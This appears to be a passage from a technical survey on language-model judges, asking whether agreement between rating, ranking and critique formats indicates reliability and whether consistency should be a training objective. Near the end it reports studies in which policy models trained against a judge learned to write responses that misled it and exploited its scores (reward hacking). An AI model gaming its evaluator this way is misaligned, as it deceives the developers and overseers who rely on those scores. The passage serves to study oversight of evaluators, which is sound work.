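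The study included two artificial exam papers that would expose such a judge, one blank and one containing the official answers. With the full marking instructions, the judges gave the blank paper zero in all 432 gradings and the official answers an average of 0.99. A developer can add similar items to any test set and compare the spread of scores before and after consistency training. A narrow spread may only mean that the answers are similar, but a judge that gives similar scores to a blank page and the official answers has collapsed.

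A judge that has copied a bias will pass this check, because its scores still vary and the two extremes are easy to recognise. Tripathi and colleagues' rewriting test is better suited to this problem and needs no labels. A developer could rewrite losing answers in a more assertive tone and measure the share of rating preferences that reverse, before and after consistency training. If that share rose from 9% towards the 35% they found for rankings, the ratings would have acquired the rankings' bias.

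## Agreement across formats as a sign of reliability

An overseer who doesn't know the right answer can still check whether a judge's rating and ranking agree. That agreement is weaker evidence of reliability if the two formats tend to fail on the same pairs.

### What agreement can reveal

The judge in the earlier example is right on 80% of pairs when rating and 70% when ranking, with independent errors. The two formats agree on 62 of every 100 pairs and are both right on 56, so an agreed verdict is right about 90% of the time, compared with 80% for a rating alone. If the overseer sends the other 38 pairs to a person, the person finds 14 of the ratings' 20 errors, or one for every 2.7 pairs checked. Random checks would find one for every five.

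Suppose instead that both formats fail on the same 10 pairs, perhaps because the judge favours confident writing in both, while their overall accuracies stay the same. The ratings are then wrong on 10 of the other 90 pairs and the rankings on 20. If those errors are independent, both formats are wrong on 2.2 of these pairs (90 × 10/90 × 20/90) and right on 62.2 (90 × 80/90 × 70/90). With the 10 shared failures, they agree on 74.4 pairs, and 84% of the agreed verdicts are right. A person who checks the 25.6 disagreements finds 7.8 of the ratings' 20 errors.

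| Overlap of errors | Agreement | Agreed verdicts that are right | Ratings' errors exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 62% | 90% | 14 of 20 |
| Both formats fail on the same 10% of pairs | 74% | 84% | 8 of 20 |
| Rankings repeat every error in the ratings | 90% | 78% | None |

In the last row, a verdict that the formats agree on is less likely to be right than a rating chosen at random, because the ratings are right on every pair where the formats disagree.

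The table follows from a general rule. Let $a$ and $b$ be the accuracies of the two formats and $w$ the share of pairs on which both are wrong. If there are no ties,

$$\text{agreement} = a+b-1+2w, \qquad P(\text{right}\mid\text{agree}) = \frac{a+b-1+w}{a+b-1+2w}.$$

If each format's accuracy stays fixed, more shared errors raise the agreement rate and make the agreed verdicts less reliable. An overseer who has estimated $a$ and $b$ from labelled pairs can work out $w$ from the agreement rate. At 74% agreement, for example, $w$ is (0.74 − 0.5)/2, or 12%. Without labels, the overseer can't tell whether agreement is high because both formats are accurate or because they make the same mistakes.

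Agreement is also weaker evidence when there are few ways to be wrong. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, consider a model that answers the same question many times. If no single wrong answer ever accounts for more than $1/L$ of the total probability of being wrong, then no wrong answer can make up more than $1/L$ of all answers, and any answer with a larger share must be right. When errors are spread evenly over three wrong answers, $L$ is 3 and a share above one third is enough. But a forced choice between two responses has only one wrong answer, so $L$ is 1 and even a unanimous verdict doesn't prove that the choice is right.

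A single judge may also make the same errors in every format because the formats rely on the same internal judgment. If, as Feldhus and colleagues argue, the formats diverge mostly in the output stage, disagreement mainly exposes faults in that stage, while a mistake in the judgment itself affects every format. Comparing formats can still expose biases specific to one of them, such as the stronger bias toward an assertive tone in rankings.

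### Evidence from panels of judges

Most studies of agreement compare different judges rather than one judge's verdicts in different formats. They are still informative, because different judges can share errors just as one judge can repeat an error across formats, but their figures don't directly apply to a single judge.

In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), which tests models on riddles from many cultures, two judges shared about two-thirds of their errors. Human graders disagreed more often on answers where the judges disagreed. Disagreement between the judges therefore helped to find difficult cases, but looking for disagreement would miss most of the judges' errors.

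Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared five judges with three human raters on answers in eight Indian languages. The table gives average correlations between pairs of raters:

| Quality rated | Judge with judge | Person with person | Judge with person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
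| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two qualities, the judges agreed with each other about as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% as strong as agreement between people. On task quality, which had verifiable requirements, it was 88% as strong. Averaging more judges helped only up to a point. Mukherjee and colleagues extrapolate that, on the first two qualities, even the average of an unlimited number of similar judges would be further from the human scores than a single human rater.

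Judges of different designs can also share errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the verdicts from three language models repeated its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Human raters were themselves divided on most of these items, so some of the "errors" may not be errors. Still, the result suggests that a second AI judge is a poor substitute for a person in checking doubtful verdicts. Sending Jev's uncertain verdicts to a language model improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when the researchers chose the cut-off with hindsight.

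Two studies went further and used disagreement to improve the criteria that judges apply. They reached different results.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, split each set of criteria into short clauses and found the ones that most divided five judges. An editor model then rewrote those clauses without seeing any human labels. On SummEval, a collection of news summaries with expert ratings, this raised agreement among the judges from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges' agreement with the experts barely changed, going from 0.501 to 0.494 on a measure of how similarly two raters order the same items. The 95% interval for that change ran from −0.037 to 0.021, which is consistent with a small improvement or a somewhat larger decline.

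As a control, the editor rewrote the same number of clauses not selected for disagreement. Agreement was then 0.572 among the judges and 0.516 with the experts. On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, the main procedure produced no gain in agreement, either among judges or with people, that met the researchers' preset criteria. Han and Kim explain that the editor can detect that a clause has several readings but not which one the human annotators had in mind, so it may settle on a clear reading that differs from theirs. The researchers suggest using disagreement to find ambiguous clauses and a few human labels to decide what those clauses should mean.

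Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, dropped contested criteria instead of rewriting them. For each criterion they counted the $n$ responses that the judges had assessed and the $m$ on which all the judges agreed, then computed

$$\hat{q} = \frac{1+m}{2+n}.$$

They kept a criterion if this score was at least 0.8. A criterion with unanimous verdicts on 9 of 10 responses scores 0.83 and passes, while one with unanimous verdicts on 8 of 10 scores 0.75 and fails. On a set of legal tasks, the filter raised the judges' agreement with human labels from a kappa of 0.604 to 0.743.

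That is a large gain, but the filter also makes the task easier because it tends to keep criteria that are simple to apply, and a lawyer may care most about the ones it removed. A criterion's score was also only weakly correlated with its agreement with human labels (0.127). The correlations of 0.56 and 0.59 on financial reports are less informative because a language model produced the reference labels. The method needs at least three judges, so a developer applying it to formats would need a rating, a ranking and a separately written critique.

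*CalibratedRubric* uses agreement only as a filter, discarding the criteria with the least support and leaving every verdict as it was. Han and Kim's procedure makes agreement the target and changes the instructions until the judges agree more, which they can do by adopting the same mistaken reading.

One of Han and Kim's test cases also shows how comparing formats can reveal an error that comparing judges would miss. The criterion required judges to fail any response that asked the user follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both passed a response that consisted only of such questions, so comparing their verdicts would have revealed no problem. But Haiku correctly wrote in its explanation that the response should fail, and comparing that critique with its verdict would have exposed the mistake. This check won't catch every error, since the judges in PRIMEAPE usually wrote explanations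 that supported their wrong verdicts.

### Evidence from one model's repeated answers

A single model's agreement with itself is closer to cross-format agreement, because the same weights produce every answer. Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers to science and mathematics questions in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, sampling 50 answers per question in each run. The models were solving problems rather than judging responses. Agreement was positively correlated with accuracy in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and subject, but the correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59.

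On a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the most self-consistent model was also the one most often wrong when its answers were consistent. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was that consistent on only 62% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports an even worse case, in which a small Llama model was right on only 28.6% of the science questions where it agreed with itself most, a lower rate than on the questions where it agreed with itself least.

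### Close pairs and distant pairs

Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that an overall agreement rate is a poor measure of a judge because it combines easy pairs with hard ones. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if two responses differ in quality by $\Delta$, the odds that the better one wins are $e^{\Delta}$ to 1. With a gap of 0.2, the odds are only 1.2 to 1, so a reversed verdict is almost as likely as a correct one and is weak evidence about the judge. With a gap of 3, the odds are 20 to 1, and a reversal is strong evidence of an error.

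Brocai and Becker tested this with six judges on school texts and student essays that people had already rated. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, so the study measures position consistency in one format, not agreement between formats. They then checked how well this consistency predicted whether a judge's final ranking matched the human one:

| Pairs used to measure consistency | Correlation with ranking accuracy |
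|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.559 |
| Closest quarter | 0.245 |
| Most distant quarter | 0.897 |

Only the last correlation was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and each is based on just 12 combinations of judge and dataset. A judge's overall consistency rate can also be misleading. On the school texts, Gemma-3-4B kept the same verdict after a swap on only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, yet their rankings matched the human one about equally well, with correlations of 0.676 and 0.691. Gemma kept its verdict on 9% of the closest quarter of pairs and 46% of the most distant quarter. Brocai and Becker argue that its verdicts on distant pairs were enough to recover a comparable ranking. Consistency on distant pairs is also an imperfect guide, since GPT-5.4-nano kept 90% of its verdicts there but did not rank the texts much better.

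The reliability of a verdict on which two formats agree depends on how difficult the pair is. Suppose half of the pairs are easy, with ratings right on 95% and rankings on 90%, and half are hard, with ratings right on 65% and rankings on 50%. Overall, ratings are right on 80% of pairs and rankings on 70%. If errors are independent within each half, an agreed verdict is right 99% of the time on easy pairs but 65% of the time on hard ones, no better than the rating alone. The combined figure of 87% understates the reliability of agreed verdicts on easy pairs and overstates it on hard ones.

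The same example shows that shared errors don't require a shared bias. The two formats are both wrong on 9% of pairs, compared with 6% if difficulty didn't vary, because both make more errors on the same difficult pairs. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that all 32 judges contradicted the human label on 38 items in one dataset, 8 in another and 4 in a third, where independent errors would predict far fewer than one. It points out that variation in difficulty could produce such clusters even without a common flaw in the models.

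Brocai and Becker's advice to focus on distant pairs suits a developer who wants to rank texts that vary widely in quality. In reinforcement learning, many pairs are close in quality because the same model wrote both responses. Agreement is least informative for these pairs, but the training depends on judging their small differences correctly.

### A measurement protocol

A developer can use a few hundred response pairs to test how well agreement across formats indicates that a particular judge is reliable. The responses should come from the model that the judge will assess, and every format should have the same criteria and information. Before collecting verdicts, the developer has to decide how to treat ties and critiques that favour neither response. The conflict rate that Wang and colleagues used is a suitable starting measure for ratings and rankings.

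Each format needs several runs on the same pairs, because some disagreement between formats is noise. Suppose two rating runs pick the same winner on 88% of pairs, two ranking runs do so on 92%, and a rating run and a ranking run agree on 75%. If random reversals are equally likely on every pair, a rating run reverses its usual verdict on about 6.4% of pairs and a ranking run on about 4.2%. Noise alone would then make the formats disagree on about 10% of pairs. They disagree on 25%, so most of the disagreement reflects a difference between the formats.

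Some judges are much noisier than others. When Han and Kim repeated their tests on news summaries, GPT-6 Luna's scores differed between two runs 24.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Stable verdicts can still be wrong, so *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), in which every judge scores every essay several times, analyses stability separately from validity.

**Correction for chance.** Two formats that guess at random between two answers agree half the time. Cohen's kappa removes this expected agreement, $p_e$, from the observed agreement, $p_o$:

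$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that two judges agreed on 78.5% of verdicts about research reports, but their kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.53. Weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement, so it suits ordered scores. Krippendorff's alpha, $1-D_o/D_e$, compares observed disagreement ($D_o$) with the disagreement expected by chance ($D_e$). It can compare all three formats at once even when verdicts are missing, which helps when some critiques support no clear winner.

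Neither measure corrects for shared errors. If A and B win equally often, kappa in the opening example is 0.24 with independent errors and 0.49 when both formats give the wrong verdict on the same 10% of pairs. Kappa doubles even though the agreed verdicts are less reliable.

The developer should report agreement separately for pairs of responses that are close in quality and pairs that are far apart. Human scores are the best guide to which pairs are close. The gap between the judge's own ratings is a poor guide, because a serious rating error could make a close pair look far apart. Disagreement between human annotators might also work, but Brocai and Becker note that nobody has systematically studied how well it tracks the gap in quality.

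People should label a random sample of agreed verdicts as well as the disagreements, since errors shared by both formats appear only where the formats agree. If 90% of 200 agreed verdicts are right, the margin of error is about 4 points, so a sample of that size can usually distinguish 90% from 84%. Within each difficulty group, the developer can then compare the share of pairs that both formats get wrong with the share expected if their errors were independent.

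On matters of taste, several people should label each pair, and judges should be compared with them fairly. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared judges with the average of three raters, the correlation for task quality rose from 0.418 to 0.519. The judges looked better than people, who agreed with each other at 0.474, partly because an average is less noisy than one person's score and so easier to match.

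A developer who has labels can also set a cut-off for how confident the judge must be before its verdict is trusted. *SCOPE* (2026) does this for rankings by combining the judge's probabilities from both response orders and accepting only confident verdicts. It guarantees a limit on the expected error rate among accepted verdicts if new response pairs resemble those used to set the cut-off. A model that changes during training can break that condition.

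**The multitrait-multimethod test.** Two measures can agree because both respond to something other than what they are supposed to measure. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a test for this in 1959. It requires at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods. For a judge, the traits could be accuracy and tone, and the methods could be ratings and rankings, with each response's share of wins serving as its ranking score. Here are invented correlations for two judges:

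| Measures compared | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy ratings and accuracy rankings | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy ratings and tone rankings | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Accuracy ratings and tone ratings | 0.30 | 0.75 |

Both judges look equally consistent in the first row, which measures what Campbell and Fiske called convergent validity. The other rows test discriminant validity, which requires correlations between different traits to be lower than the correlation between the same trait measured in two ways. Judge 2 fails this test, and its scores for both traits seem to reflect one general impression, perhaps based on length or style. Campbell and Fiske also asked whether the correlations between traits follow a similar pattern under every method.

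In practice, the first condition can hold when the others don't. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) measured personality traits in simulated users. On two sets of conversations, different methods of measuring the same trait had average correlations of 0.69 and 0.61, but only 75% and 63% of the tests met all three discriminant criteria.

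This test can reveal one kind of shared error without labeled correct answers. However, even an excellent judge will fail it unless the responses include accurate ones with a poor tone and inaccurate ones with a good tone. The test also can't detect a mistake about one trait that both formats repeat, such as accepting the same false date.

Deliberately changing the responses can reveal some errors that agreement across formats misses. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that judges scored 0.945 for ignoring changes that should not affect a verdict but 0.319 for responding to changes that should. The judges usually detected when a claim became broader but often missed when it became more certain. A judge with this weakness could give consistent verdicts across formats because it misses the change in all of them.

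### What training does to the signal

Agreement is useful because two formats with different errors rarely agree unless they are right. Training for consistency gives them another way to agree. Suppose training makes the ratings in the opening example copy the rankings on half of the pairs where they disagree. Of the 14 pairs where only the rankings were right, 7 become right in both formats. Of the 24 where only the ratings were right, 12 become wrong in both. If correct labels settle the same 19 disagreements instead, agreement is identical but its meaning is very different:

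| Training | Agreement | Agreed verdicts that are right | Ratings' errors exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 90% | 14 of 20 |
| Ratings copy rankings on half of the disagreements | 81% | 78% | 7 of 25 |
| Correct labels settle half of the disagreements | 81% | 93% | 7 of 13 |

An overseer who kept using the old figure of 90% would trust the copied verdicts too much and the corrected ones slightly too little. The developer has to repeat the labelling after training to tell the two cases apart.

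Khanbayov and Kurban observed this loss in a model that reads charts. They redrew each chart in eight styles without changing the data, so the correct answer stayed the same. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on its own majority answers for five types of chart and held out two other types. In five runs, the majority answer's accuracy fell by 4 to 21 points on the trained types and by 10 to 27 points on the held-out ones.

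They also measured the chance that a correct majority answer had more agreement behind it than a wrong one. In every run, this chance fell by 0.014 to 0.124 on the trained chart types and rose by 0.009 to 0.100 on the held-out types. Agreement therefore became a worse sign of correctness on the types where training had rewarded it, and a slightly better one on the held-out types. But on the held-out types, the model's answers also agreed with each other more while more of them were wrong, so an agreement cut-off chosen before training could accept more errors afterwards.

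This result gives some reason to keep one format out of consistency training and use it only as a check. Suppose separately written critiques identify the better response on 75% of pairs, with errors independent of both other formats, and training makes the ratings copy the rankings completely. The ratings are now wrong on 30% of pairs, and comparing them with the rankings reveals none of those errors. The critiques still disagree with the ratings on 75% of those errors. When the critiques and ratings agree, they are right 87.5% of the time, down from 92% before training because the ratings have become less accurate.

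The critiques may not stay independent, because the same weights produce all three formats and training can affect behaviour it never rewards. Liang and colleagues' judge, for example, became more consistent across response orders although its reward never compared them. If consistency training makes critiques favour the same responses as the rankings, the critiques will become a weaker check, as the ratings did. Khanbayov and Kurban held out chart types, not formats, so their result doesn't establish how often this would happen.

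A developer can test whether training has made the ratings and critiques share more errors by labelling the same pairs before and after training and comparing how many of the ratings' errors the critiques expose. The critiques must not be the anchor that the ratings are trained to match, because that would train the critiques' errors directly into the ratings. The developer also should not choose between training runs by how well the critiques agree with the ratings, because that would favour runs with the shared errors that the held-out critiques are supposed to reveal.

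## Whether consistency should be a training objective

The case for training an evaluator to agree with itself across formats rests on four premises:

1. A verdict should depend on the response, not on the form of the question.
2. When two verdicts contradict each other, at least one is wrong.
3. Training for agreement corrects the wrong verdict more often than it corrupts the right one.
4. The gain outweighs the loss of disagreement as a warning.

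Someone can accept that contradictions are faults and still doubt that training is the way to remove them. The case for making consistency a training objective has the weakest evidence on this second point.

### Should the form of the question matter?

A developer uses an evaluator to learn about a response. If an answer does better merely because the developer asked for a rating rather than a ranking or critique, a model trained on those ratings learns to suit the judge's prompt as well as the user.

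One argument against training for consistency is that ratings and rankings can answer different questions. Suppose one answer tells an adult to take 8 grams of paracetamol a day and another says 10 grams. A pass-or-fail rating should fail both, because the usual maximum is 4 grams, but a comparison should still pick the 8-gram answer as less dangerous. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) argues that judges are better at comparing responses than at measuring them, but accepts that a safety threshold needs an absolute score. In the data that Sood reanalysed, 61% of the judge's scores were exactly 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. When two scores differed, a stronger model rated the higher-scoring response as better 73.6% of the time.

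The objection narrows the premise but does not refute it. Rating and ranking also both imply which of two responses is better, and that judgement should not depend on the format if the criteria and information are the same. A consistency reward should therefore compare how the two formats order the responses, and it should not penalise a judge that fails two bad answers and then prefers one of them.

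### Must one of the verdicts be wrong?

If a question has a right answer, one response cannot be both better and worse than another, so a judge that reverses its preference has made a mistake. But many contradictions are not reversals. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 gave equal ratings to 59.8% of 7,000 pairs but called only 3.9% of them ties when it compared the responses directly. In 3,662 pairs, the ratings tied although the reference labels favoured one response, and the direct comparisons picked that response 78.5% of the time. The ratings were too coarse to express differences that the judge could detect, and training the comparisons to match them would have removed more than 2,800 correct choices.

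A developer can meet this objection by treating a tie as a missing verdict and rewarding the judge only for removing reversals. Matters of taste are harder because both verdicts may be reasonable, as with the student who priced one bet higher but chose the other. A developer who picks one verdict is then choosing what to value rather than correcting an error.

### Does training correct more than it corrupts?

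Suppose that two formats disagree on a share $D$ of pairs and that neither produces ties. On each of those pairs, exactly one verdict is right. If training settles every disagreement, and a share $c$ of them in favour of the right verdict, the average accuracy of the two formats changes by

$$D\left(c-\tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

The third premise is that $c$ exceeds one half. In the earlier example, where ratings are right on 80% of pairs and rankings on 70%, $c$ is 63% if the rankings are changed to match the ratings and 37% if the ratings are changed to match the rankings.

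A consistency loss contains no information about which verdict is right, so it does not by itself push $c$ above one half. A developer can estimate $c$ before training by labelling some disagreements. If the proposed anchor is right on 63 of 100, with a margin of error of about 9 points, it is probably the better format. But the developer can also train on those labels directly, so consistency training adds something only if it extends the anchor's advantage to a much larger set of unlabelled pairs.

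The evidence that it does so is encouraging but indirect. When Whitehouse and colleagues rewarded a ranking judge for being right in both orders, about 5 of every 8 resolved conflicts became consistently right, which puts $c$ near 60%. However, their reward used known winners, and both verdicts were rankings. Liang and colleagues got better results from training a judge on its own votes than on human labels, but again within one format. The choice of reward also mattered. When they replaced the bonus for similar critiques with one based on how certain the judge was of the words it generated, a smaller judge's average score on two benchmarks fell from 68.2 to 65.4. They suspect that the judge had learned to be confident in its mistakes.

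### What the warning is worth

In the example, a person who checks the 38 pairs in every 100 where the ratings and rankings disagree raises the ratings' accuracy to 94%. If the rankings always match the ratings, there are no disagreements to show which pairs to check, and checking 38 pairs at random would raise accuracy to only about 88%. An overseer with time to check verdicts therefore has good reason not to train the disagreements away.

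A developer can avoid this loss, however, by saving a copy of the judge before training and running it in both formats on a sample of responses. Disagreements between the formats will still point to doubtful verdicts, but the check requires extra calls.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* tested two other warnings a developer can use, on 500 prompts: how much a judge's score varied over five runs, and how wide an interval the judge gave when asked for its uncertainty. Each had a correlation of 0.26 with the benefit of consulting a more reliable judge. If the developer could consult that judge on a quarter of the prompts, choosing those with the widest intervals captured 26% of the possible gain, compared with 5% for choosing those with the smallest gap between the top two scores. These warnings are useful but weak. The intervals should also have contained the reference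 score 95% of the time, but did so only 74% of the time.

Checking for disagreement between formats also misses some serious failures. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a rating judge to train Llama-3.1-8B in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, and the model learned to write responses that misled judges. On a separate benchmark, GPT-4.1 compared the trained Llama's creative writing with Gemini 2.0 Flash's and preferred Llama's about 90% of the time. The rating and ranking judges were different models, but they accepted the same bad responses, so checking whether they agreed would not have revealed the problem.

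People who oversee individual decisions can use a disagreement between formats as a warning. During reinforcement learning, nobody reads most verdicts, so a disagreement helps only if a program responds to it, for example by leaving the pair of responses out of training.

### Does a consistent judge train a better model?

A developer who uses a judge as a reward model cares most about the resulting model. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing how the judge's consistency affects that model. In its experiments, a single model writes responses, judges them and then trains on its own preferences.

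The model supplies two preferences for each pair of responses. One is explicit and comes from a prompt that asks which response is better. The other is implicit in the training method, direct preference optimization, which makes preferred responses more probable. Apart from a term that is the same for every response to a question, the implicit score is

$$\beta\,\big(\log p_{\text{now}}-\log p_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

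Here $p_{\text{now}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the current model and a fixed reference model assign to the response, and $\beta$ sets the scale. A response scores highly if the current model is much more likely to write it than the reference model is. In ordinary self-rewarding training, where the judge rated responses one at a time, the explicit and implicit preferences conflicted on about half of the pairs, which is the rate expected by chance.

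Zhou and colleagues switched to a ranking prompt and added a consistency loss. When either preference is held with more than 70% confidence, the loss pulls the other towards it. The model then learns from a pair of responses only if both preferences favour the same one. After three rounds, Mistral-7B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 had risen from 10.8% to 24.9%. Ordinary self-rewarding training left it at 10.7%.

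To separate the parts of the method, Zhou and colleagues repeated the last round from the same starting model:

| Training in the last round | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None (start of the round) | 18.5% |
| Full method | 24.9% |
| Without the consistency loss | 22.7% |
| Without preference training on agreed pairs | 22.4% |

The consistency loss added 2.2 points to a gain of 4.2. Some of that increase could be chance, since the benchmark has 805 prompts and a win rate near 25% has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points. The increase may also owe little to better judging. The implicit score consists of the model's own probabilities for writing each response, so a loss that changes the score also changes how the model writes. The last row of the table shows this effect, where the win rate rose by 3.9 points even without the separate preference training.

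On a benchmark of labelled pairs, verdicts that both preferences agreed on were more accurate than either preference alone. With the stronger of two starting models, the agreed verdicts became more accurate over successive rounds of consistency training, while those from ordinary self-rewarding training became less accurate. This is some evidence against the worry that training makes agreement meaningless, although the two methods used different judging prompts.

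No published experiment seems to have trained one copy of a model with a consistency-trained judge and another with a judge that lacked the consistency training but was otherwise identical. *FairJudge* suggests that its judge would give a more reliable reward, and the judge's agreement with the RewardBench labels was 84.8%, compared with 82.1% for the base model. But the researchers did not use the judge to train another model. Liang and colleagues also evaluated only on benchmarks.

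The computing required is one likely reason. A full training run with a reasoning judge took Liu, Yu and colleagues about 120 hours on 64 processors, or about 7,700 processor-hours, and a comparison requires at least two runs. Hong and colleagues call separate training runs the strongest test of a judge, but they used a knockout tournament among eight responses. The winners their judge selected had a creative-writing win rate 7.6 points higher than those selected by a judge trained on verdicts alone. Their judge had no consistency objective, but a developer could run the same tournament with and without one. This would show whether the objective helps the judge select better responses, but not what a model learns from thousands of such selections.

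Measures of judgment quality are a poor substitute for this experiment. Zhang and colleagues used judges with different output formats to train two small models on medical and scientific questions. A stronger model then graded the results on four test sets, which gave 16 comparisons for each change of format.

| Formats compared | Best results after training | Critiques supported verdicts more often |
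|---|---|---|
| Ratings from 0 to 10, or true/false verdicts | Ratings, in 10 of 16 | True/false, in 7 of 8 settings |
| Verdict first, critique first, or no critique | Verdict first, in 12 of 16 (two of them ties) | Verdict first rather than critique first, in 7 of 8 settings |

Training on ratings usually produced the better model, even though critiques supported the ratings less often. Ratings did better in 7 of 8 comparisons with the more capable judge, GPT-OSS-20B, but in only 3 with the small Qwen2.5-3B. Many of the gaps were tiny. One of the larger ones was on ResearchQA, where ratings raised a model's score from 0.557 to 0.589.

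Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage to finer rewards. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of responses that all earn the same reward, and ratings reduced the number of such groups in seven of eight settings. A consistency objective that pulled ratings towards a coarser format could therefore make a judge more consistent but its rewards less useful for training. When judges gave the verdict first, training results were better and critiques were more consistent. But the order of the output also changed the judges' accuracy and leniency, so the greater consistency may not have caused the better results.

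### Alternatives to consistency training

A developer who uses only one format has no contradictions between formats to remove, but still has to choose a format that suits the task. In the main test of *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 rated four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its ratings correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt, because most of the variation in scores was between prompts. Picking the top-rated response improved on a random pick by only 21% as much as a perfect choice would have.

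Comparisons did much better when there were only two responses, achieving 61.2% of the possible improvement compared with 21.1% for ratings. With four responses and every pair compared, ratings did better. GPT-4.1-mini achieved 12.3% with comparisons and 26.2% with ratings, and GPT-5 achieved 68.6% and 79.8%. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. The four-response tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts, but they show why a developer should test a format on the kind of choice the evaluator will make. Comparisons are also slower in training. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning took roughly six times as long with a ranking judge as with a rating judge.

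Averaging over formats keeps every verdict and leaves the disagreements visible. To improve accuracy, it needs either degrees of confidence or a third format, because when two yes-or-no verdicts conflict, the best policy is always to follow the more accurate format. If ratings are right on 80% of pairs, rankings on 70% and critiques on 75%, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right on 84.5%. Shared errors would reduce the gain over ratings alone. For eight responses, the vote takes 44 calls (8 ratings, 28 comparisons and 8 critiques), while ratings alone take 8.

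Reading the scores more precisely usually takes fewer resources than training for consistency. In the 500-prompt test, one rating per response left a tie for first place on 99% of prompts. Averaging five ratings cut this to 29% and raised accuracy in picking the best response from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rating only the top two responses again, and only when they were close, achieved 51.0% with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20. TrustJudge's weighted averages serve the same purpose where the developer can see the model's probabilities. Wang and colleagues used these averages to select training examples, and their results are more direct evidence of a benefit to a trained model than any study of a consistency-trained judge has provided.

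Recalibrating the scores of five judges, by stretching or compressing the scale to fit reference labels, improved the overall correlation by about 23%. It did not improve the choice of responses, because it left their order unchanged. Recalibration can still make ratings easier to interpret. Sood fitted the odds rule to labelled data and found that when two responses differed by 0.1 on the judge's scale from 0 to 1, the higher-scored one had about a 60% chance of being better. A developer can get win probabilities this way without retraining the judge.

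Clearer criteria deal with contradictions that arise because the judge weighs things differently in each format, and they also make judges more accurate. Liu, Yu and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter judge specific criteria for each request, written by the stronger model that served as their reference. Agreement with that model, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.42 to 0.61 for the untrained judge and from 0.88 to 0.90 for a trained version. Models trained with the improved judge still learned to exploit it. Their scores from the judge kept rising while their scores from the reference model eventually fell. Nothing suggests that agreement between formats would prevent this.

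Unlike these alternatives, consistency training can give a faster format the accuracy of a slower one. If a judge's comparisons are clearly more accurate than its ratings on labelled pairs, a developer can collect comparisons once, train the ratings to match them, and then use only ratings during reinforcement learning. That would avoid most of the sixfold increase in time. The labelled pairs also show whether the ratings became more accurate or merely more consistent. If the faster format is already more accurate, the developer can use it without consistency training.
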